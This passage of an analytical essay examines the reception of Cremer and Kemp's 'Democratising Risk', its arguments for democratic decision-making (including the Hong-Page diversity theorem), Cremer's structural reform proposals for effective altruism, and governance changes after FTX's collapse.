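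Funders' promises also can't show how many people keep quiet. Cremer wrote that many effective altruists had thanked her privately for writing what they would not dare to write. An anonymous commenter said that open disagreement would probably end their chances of getting a job or a grant from an EA organisation. Outsiders can't check such statements, and people may hide their names for other reasons, but a survey of published criticism would miss anyone who kept quiet. Writing criticism can also be hard for reasons unrelated to funders. One commenter said that Cremer and Kemp had full-time research jobs and still found the work draining, and that it would be almost impossible for someone without such a job.

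Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later addressed the problem from a funder's perspective in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*. He told a group of anonymous critics that a funder has to judge applicants but should avoid creating perverse incentives. He said the foundation tried not to penalise people for their beliefs, though he sympathised with anyone whose work suited only one funder and who felt they had to be careful.

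No evidence has emerged that a funder retaliated against Cremer or Kemp. After the paper came out, Cremer wrote under the name CarlaZoeC that effective altruists had "so far been kind towards me", and FHI kept paying for her doctorate. A funder could still have penalized them less openly, since applicants rarely learn why they were turned down.

### Was the paper the problem?

The most popular critical comments offered a simpler explanation for the hostility, that reviewers had thought the paper was bad. A commenter called Rubi wrote that it took on too much at once, often asserted a case with a citation or two instead of arguing it, and ignored obvious counterarguments, such as how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. Rubi found the result polemical and believed this was the main cause of the reaction. Rubi also argued that a field is in a terrible state if people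 lose money for challenging its dominant view, but that it is fine for them to lose money for poor work, though Rubi thought this paper was nowhere near bad enough for that.

Cremer replied that the paper had to be broad because the problems were connected, and that many of the field's key texts were just as broad. If she and Kemp had kept to one topic, as Rubi advised, she said, the paper would no longer have been a critique of the TUA. She said they were pointing out unanswered questions and doubtful assumptions, not arguing against the TUA itself, and that people should read the paper much as they would a research agenda. She thought no other work in the field had to answer every possible objection.

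Rubi answered that pointing out doubtful assumptions is a way of arguing against something, and that the request had been for replies to only the most obvious objections. Rubi was right about this. A research agenda can cover a lot of ground without settling anything, so Cremer's defence answers the complaint about breadth well. But an agenda should still show which questions other people have already tried to answer, and the paper did not do this for differential technological development. Cremer also said that she and Kemp took clear positions on some matters, such as the need for a more diverse field and for democratic policy-making, so those parts of the paper need the kind of argument Rubi wanted.

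Poor quality might explain harsh reviews, but not why anyone would bring up funding. One commenter found the reported warning odd, like something "only cartoon villains would say". If a colleague thinks a paper is right, it ought to be published even if that has drawbacks, and if they think it is wrong, they can say so without mentioning donors. Several people who disagreed with much of the paper saw no reason to withhold it, and one wrote that it was well within the normal range of academic dissent.

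They were reading version 28, though, and the reviewers had seen earlier drafts. Cremer said that she and Kemp had put a huge amount of work into changing the tone, and one early reviewer assumed that the final paper was much better than the draft. Cremer attributed the complaints about rigour to hurt feelings and loyalty to the community, because in her experience they came only from effective altruists whom the paper had upset. But she was judging her own critics' motives, and readers upset by a paper can still be right about its faults. Some reviewers may well have both disliked the paper and feared for their funding.

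### The early draft with Torres

A further complaint arose when Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, disclosed having worked on the paper. A commenter reported that Torres had claimed on Twitter to be a co-author of a "penultimate" version. The commenter called it extremely deceptive of Cremer and Kemp to leave this out of the paper and the forum post. Cremer had said that she and Kemp were both longtermists, and another commenter remarked that the third author would have given a very different answer.

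Cremer dated the collaboration much earlier. She wrote that Torres and Kemp invited her in December 2020 to look at and work on a very early draft. She found the arguments promising but thought the tone and content needed major rewriting. She said the collaboration ended because she and Kemp wanted to take the paper in a different direction and expected working with Torres to be difficult, and because Torres had already published large parts of the draft as a short book. She and Kemp removed the sections Torres had supplied and cited the book where they drew on it, and she said Torres agreed to this. She also thought Torres had different aims, since Torres by then wanted to warn other people against EA.

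Cremer said that the people she described in her post knew nothing about the early draft, and that the paper was completely different by the time they commented. If so, Torres's involvement can't explain the pressure not to publish. Outsiders have only her word for this, as they do for the pressure itself, and "very early" is hard to reconcile with "penultimate".

The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Cremer acknowledged that Torres's name led many effective altruists to dismiss an argument, and that this was one reason for ending the co-authorship. She and Kemp had also decided not to advertise how much their criticisms overlapped with Torres's. They could reasonably want readers to judge the arguments on their merits, but the post was partly about how reviewers had reacted to the paper. Readers trying to judge those reactions would have wanted to know the paper's history, and a line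 in the acknowledgements would have been enough to tell them.

### Republication and influence

The paper reappeared on 3 September 2024 as the 50-page second chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The publisher's abstract for Cremer and Kemp's chapter suggests that "abandonment of the TUA" would make the field more democratic and diverse. In 2021 Cremer had answered "No" to the question of whether researchers should abandon the TUA entirely, and said anyone who wanted to work on it was free to do so. Someone else may have written the abstract, but it presents the paper as reaching a firmer conclusion than a research agenda would.

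The paper's inclusion in an anthology shows that the editors valued it, but changing how a field works is much harder. The clearest signs of its influence are small. The grant recommender who wanted criticism to be well argued also wrote that the paper had made them give less weight to technological determinism and see the value of more precise terms such as "extinction risk". By November 2023, at least 15 other forum posts had linked to Cremer's announcement. Most were about funding, criticism or how the movement was run, and only two had longtermism in their titles.

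## Her case for democratic decisions and her proposals for effective altruism

Like most of those forum posts, Cremer's next proposals were about how effective altruism was run. She and Kemp had already given the general argument for them in the last main section of "Democratising Risk". Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define democracy as rule by many people who think in different ways, have equal power, and deliberate before combining their preferences, for example by majority vote.

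Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for wanting more democracy in the study and management of existential risk. First, humanity's future is a shared project, so anyone who excludes some people's views needs a compelling argument for doing so. Second, diverse groups make better judgements. Third, voters restrain extreme measures because they would have to live with the results.

The appeal to a shared project is a moral argument, so it would hold even if voters were no wiser than experts. It applies best to questions of value, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. On factual questions, such as how fast a virus spreads, the case for democracy depends on the claim about judgement.

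### Do diverse groups judge better?

Cremer and Kemp base that claim on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In Hong and Page's model, the members of a group search for the best solution to a problem, each with their own method of finding improvements. When one gets stuck, another carries on from the same point, and the group stops when nobody can improve the answer. Hong and Page proved that a randomly chosen group will, with probability one, do better than an equally large group of the individually best searchers. The proof needs several conditions:

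- everyone agrees on which solutions are better, and nobody's method ever makes an answer worse;
- no single person finds the best solution from every starting point;
- wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the pool can improve on it;
- the group is large, and the pool from which it comes is much larger.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that these conditions make the theorem almost trivial. A large enough random group contains every method in the pool, and someone in the pool can always improve on any answer but the best, so the group must reach the best one. The top performers from a huge pool are copies of the same searcher, who by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson concluded that the theorem can't support claims about diversity in real groups. The theorem can still usefully illustrate how similar experts get stuck in the same places,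 but it gives no reason to think real groups meet its conditions.

The theorem requires everyone to agree on which solutions are better, which makes it a poor fit for existential risk. Cremer and Kemp's main complaint about the field is that people disagree about which futures are good. They could apply the theorem only to factual questions, but researchers can rarely check whether one forecast of an unprecedented disaster was better than another.

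Landemore extended Hong and Page's result to politics. She argues that a society does best to include everyone in its decisions, because it can't know in advance which problems it will face or whose way of thinking will help. Deliberation lets people improve on each other's ideas, and voting lets their individual errors cancel. She claims this advantage only on average, so a small group of wise people could still do better than a democracy on a particular question.

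Averaging guesses can cancel out their errors. Suppose the true answer is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16. Their squared errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Their average guess is 11, and each guess is 5 away from it, so the spread (the average squared distance from the group's guess) is 25. The group's squared error is 1, which is 26 minus 25. This subtraction works for any set of guesses, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members.

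If the two people instead guess 14 and 16, their squared errors are again 16 and 36, but both guesses are too high. The average is 15, the spread is 1 and the group's squared error is 25, so the person who guessed 14 would have done better alone. Diversity doesn't guarantee a good answer, since adding a third person who guesses 40 to the original pair would move the average from 11 to about 21.

The arithmetic supports Cremer's complaint that a field of similar people will make similar mistakes. It suggests recruiting people whose mistakes differ from those of the existing experts, which is a much smaller change than giving everyone an equal vote. The public can share errors too, especially about disasters that nobody has experienced.

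### Voters as a brake

Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future, a trade that techno-utopian reasoning could recommend. They also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that the public has little desire to use nuclear weapons.

But Cremer and Kemp's main examples of dangerous emergency powers, the Patriot Act and the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, come from a democracy. They call existing democracies "deeply imperfect", and could reply that a citizens' assembly with time to deliberate would be more careful than a frightened legislature. They also count the public's caution about genetically modified organisms and nuclear power in democracy's favour. But caution about one danger can increase another,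 for instance if a country that rejects nuclear power burns more coal.

Another objection is that future people can't vote, although these decisions may affect them more than anyone. Present voters may all favour the present, and voting can't cancel a bias that everyone shares. But research institutes and foundations don't include future people either. Their absence is a reason to give them advocates in a democratic process, and it doesn't give researchers a special right to speak for them.

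"Democratise" is also vague. Cremer and Kemp use it for surveys, citizens' assemblies, a more diverse research field, and a rule that policy recommendations should wait until ordinary citizens approve them. These would distribute power very differently. A survey only informs whoever makes the decision, and hiring a wider range of researchers leaves the people who hire them in charge, whereas requiring citizens' approval gives them a veto.

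### The proposals of February 2022

Cremer made more specific proposals after funders responded to her forum post by saying they wanted to support criticism of EA. She drafted *EA Structural Reforms*, an undated list of changes, with comments from Kemp, to circulate among the funders. In February 2022 she spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for similar measures. She then emailed him and his team at the Forethought Foundation, a research organisation, with steps for testing decentralised decisions. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, she writes that none of her suggestions led to anything, and that MacAskill told her that opinion among the leadership was quite diverse.

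The document has two lists. List A contains ideas she was "pretty sure about", and she wanted EA to hire someone full-time to work out how to introduce them:

- legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers;
- funding sources on every institution's website, and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grant-making;
- a 50% cut, within five years, in each institution's reliance on EA money;
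- collective decisions on EA grants, also within five years;
- conference debates between leaders and people who disagree with them, in place of friendly interviews;
- more openness about who gets into conferences and about the leaders' private meetings;
- a yearly online forum where members vote on their worries, and a central organisation promises in advance to address the top few.

List B contains ideas that she thought needed study before being adopted. They include full access for good journalists, more staff from outside EA, a survey of intellectual diversity, and taking strategy, funding and hiring decisions away from directors and chief executives. She also suggested a "counter foundation" to investigate EA and other philanthropy. Independent people would run it, and its minimum budget would rise with EA's other spending so that funders could not underfund it.

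Collective grant-making was the most radical item on List A. She proposed starting with groups that would each use a different procedure to distribute small pots of money in a safe cause area. They would collect and weigh arguments in public before voting. One option was quadratic voting, in which people receive a budget of credits and can cast several votes for one grant by spending the square of that number, so three votes take nine credits. People can show strong support this way, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. Subject experts would always take part, and their views would carry suitable weight. Meanwhile, randomly selected effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

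Cremer's plan was more cautious than the word "democratic" suggests, but the document gave almost no reasons for its proposals. She wrote that she would only type out her reasons if she got "a clear signal that this is worth my time". Her reluctance is understandable after the dispute over the paper, but it made the list easier for funders to ignore.

The most basic objection to collective grant-making is that a community doesn't own its donors' money. A foundation could agree to be bound by a vote, but nobody can make it agree, and a donor who dislikes the result can leave. One forum commenter argued similarly that because each organisation decides whose money to take, enforcing a limit on funding would need some kind of blacklist, and whoever kept it would gain the sort of power Cremer wanted to reduce. Another asked who would be entitled to vote. Anyone can call themselves an effective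 altruist, so an interested group could sign up its friends before a large grant. Random selection would help only if someone first decided who was in the pool.

In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) argued that general calls for reform fail because EA has no chief executive and often nobody is formally responsible for a problem, so demands need to target a particular person or project. This partly explains what happened to Cremer's list, but MacAskill was a trustee of one of the movement's main charities in 2022 and could have proposed several of her measures there. He also estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the money for building the EA movement, so power over funding was much more concentrated than the lack of a leader suggests.

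### The Vox essay and PELTIV

After the collapse of FTX, Cremer argued in her January 2023 Vox essay that EA had relied on the good intentions of individuals when it needed institutions that limit risk-taking. She blamed effective altruists for failing to build "an environment in which they could be wrong safely", not for misjudging Bankman-Fried. She disagreed with the many critics who blamed longtermism or utilitarianism, though she gave longtermism a smaller role. People who make a mistake about the far future will never find out, she argued, so a movement that wants to maximise its impact can keep going in the wrong direction.

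Her main new evidence was a draft document from CEA that someone leaked to her in 2019. Staff were testing a score called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", which they meant to give to EA conference attendees. The criteria included integrity, conscientiousness, IQ and "being value-aligned". People would earn points for an IQ above 120 and lose points for an IQ of 100. Those who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those who worked on AI or for EA organisations scored highest. The draft listed real people as test cases and equated 13 points with 3 million "aligned dollars".

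Cremer wrote that the document was clearly a draft, and that the person behind it told her CEA had dropped the idea. She said he agreed that the community should know about the experiment, but that nobody told them. Her essay includes no statement from CEA. The document fits her 2020 complaint that EA valued agreement and intelligence too highly, since somebody at its central organisation had tried to put both into a formula. But it isn't evidence that CEA ever chose or rejected anyone by their score.

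Cremer proposed that EA test different ways of making decisions. Student groups could run online debates on questions about global risk, think tanks could hold citizens' assemblies, and Open Philanthropy could pay for a new organisation to compare the results and publish the data. She presented this as a test of her own views and wrote that the results would show "how exactly I am wrong". The tests would be hard to score, because researchers can check a group's forecasts for next year but can't wait a century to see whether it chose the best way to prevent extinction. Any score would be a proxy for good judgement, and she warns elsewhere in the essay about optimising for proxies.

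Vox disclosed in Cremer's essay that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded a grant in August 2022 to Future Perfect, a section of the site, for a reporting project that Vox later paused. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) gave the amount as $200,000. Dylan Matthews, who wrote that article, also declined to blame longtermism as such. He blamed an "immature and myopic" culture and called for much stronger guardrails. Chappell (2022), in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, agreed with him about the culture but thought the article drew the wrong lessons.

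### Would her measures have exposed the fraud?

Cremer's proposals probably would not have prevented FTX's collapse, although some of them could have reduced the damage. In the Vox essay, she mostly limited herself to claiming that rewards for whistleblowers and democratic control of grants would likely have reduced EA's exposure to Bankman-Fried. She went a little further in the New Yorker, saying that she had not been trying to catch a specific risk, but believed the crash would have been less likely if EA had encouraged whistleblowers and relied less on a few donors.

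A colleague at FHI objected on the forum that her criticisms were only loosely related to the fraud, and that a critic isn't vindicated whenever the thing they criticise has a scandal. He was right on the second point, but in August 2022 she had tweeted that EA was unwilling to adopt safeguards and relied on an image of itself as well-intentioned and clever, which is closer to what went wrong than he allowed. In the essay she agreed with people who said her warnings were not specific enough to count as prophecy.

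Her whistleblower scheme was for members of EA organisations, but the people who knew about the fraud worked for Bankman-Fried. American law already protected them as whistleblowers, and the financial regulator offered rewards of 10 to 30% of the penalties it collected. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed CEA and 80,000 Hours, later hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. Zach Robinson, who ran the charity's American arm, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud.

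But Time magazine reported in 2023 that people who left Alameda in 2018 had complained to leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried's conduct. A trusted channel for complaints might have brought these warnings to more people, who could then have kept more distance from him.

Better reporting of conflicts of interest would also have made Sam Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement easier to see. His FTX Foundation gave money to Effective Ventures, and two of the charity's trustees had roles at the foundation, Nick Beckstead as chief executive and MacAskill as an adviser. None of this would have revealed the state of FTX's accounts. Robinson thinks that even the stricter donor checks his organisation adopted later would probably have missed the fraud, because finding it would have taken an audit by financial experts. Large investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank missed it.

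More varied funding would have helped most, because some projects at Effective Ventures had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Critics replied that Bankman-Fried's money was the biggest step away from dependence on Open Philanthropy, and that the FTX Foundation had let many outsiders choose grants on its behalf. That objection applies to a general call for more donors, but not to Cremer's proposal that institutions raise money from outside EA, because Bankman-Fried's money came from within it.

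Timing is a bigger problem for her case. Her targets for outside funding and collective grants were five years away, but FTX collapsed nine months after she met MacAskill. Little of what she proposed would have been in place by then, even if he had agreed to everything that day. Voters would also have known no more about FTX's accounts than the experts did, so their errors would not have cancelled out.

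### Reforms since 2022

EA organisations have adopted several measures similar to the ordinary governance items on List A. Robinson reports that by October 2024 Effective Ventures had improved its whistleblower protections, required its board members and chief executives to report conflicts of interest, and replaced every member of both its boards. It also checked the background of anyone who gave more than $50,000.

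Wise, Gooen and Donald also ran a small project on reform in 2023. Its results, listed in *2023 project on reforms in EA*, included advice for boards and a guide to raising concerns. They found few clear improvements, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a given change would help or do harm. Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, argued that ordinary workplace rules are not enough for grantmakers whose friends see them as a source of money. jefftk (2023), in *Make CoI Policies Public*, noted that Animal Charity Evaluators and GiveWell, which both recommend charities, already published their conflict-of-interest policies.

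The largest structural change was the decision to break up Effective Ventures. In December 2023 it announced that its projects would become independent, which its *EV updates* described as decentralising the movement. 80,000 Hours (2025) left in May 2025 with its own boards. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds decided to leave as a single organisation, and CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* gave a target date of 1 July 2025. They missed that date, and CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reported that CEA was still part of Effective Ventures. The British arm, EV UK (2025), expected to wind down in 2026 or later.

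The break-up gives each project its own board and keeps one project's legal troubles from spreading to the rest. It doesn't give members a vote or change who supplies the money, and the merger puts CEA and a grant-maker in the same organization. The EA Forum's 2023 "donation election", in which users voted on how to divide a fund, may be the closest thing to Cremer's small experiments, but it lacked the random selection and special role for experts that she proposed. No major EA funder has publicly handed control of its grants to a vote.

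There is little evidence that Cremer caused any of these reforms. Robinson attributes them mainly to the FTX crisis and the scrutiny that followed, and he traces the new misconduct rules to allegations against a board member. He understood that the boards had begun to discuss reform before the collapse, though they did little until afterwards. Her list may have had some influence on the 2023 project, since Wise read nearly all the forum's posts and comments on reform from the previous year, when people were discussing Cremer's proposals. But whistleblower protection and conflict-of-interest rules are standard advice for any charity, so their adoption isn't evidence of Cremer's influence.

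An insider supported Cremer's complaint that leaders had resisted change. Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over disagreements with the board and EA's leaders. In a statement quoted in the forum post *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, she wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and then been "uninterested in reforms or investigations after the fraud was revealed". Robinson opposed a further public inquiry. He doubted it would uncover much, and the Mintz investigation and related work had already cost over $750,000 in legal fees.
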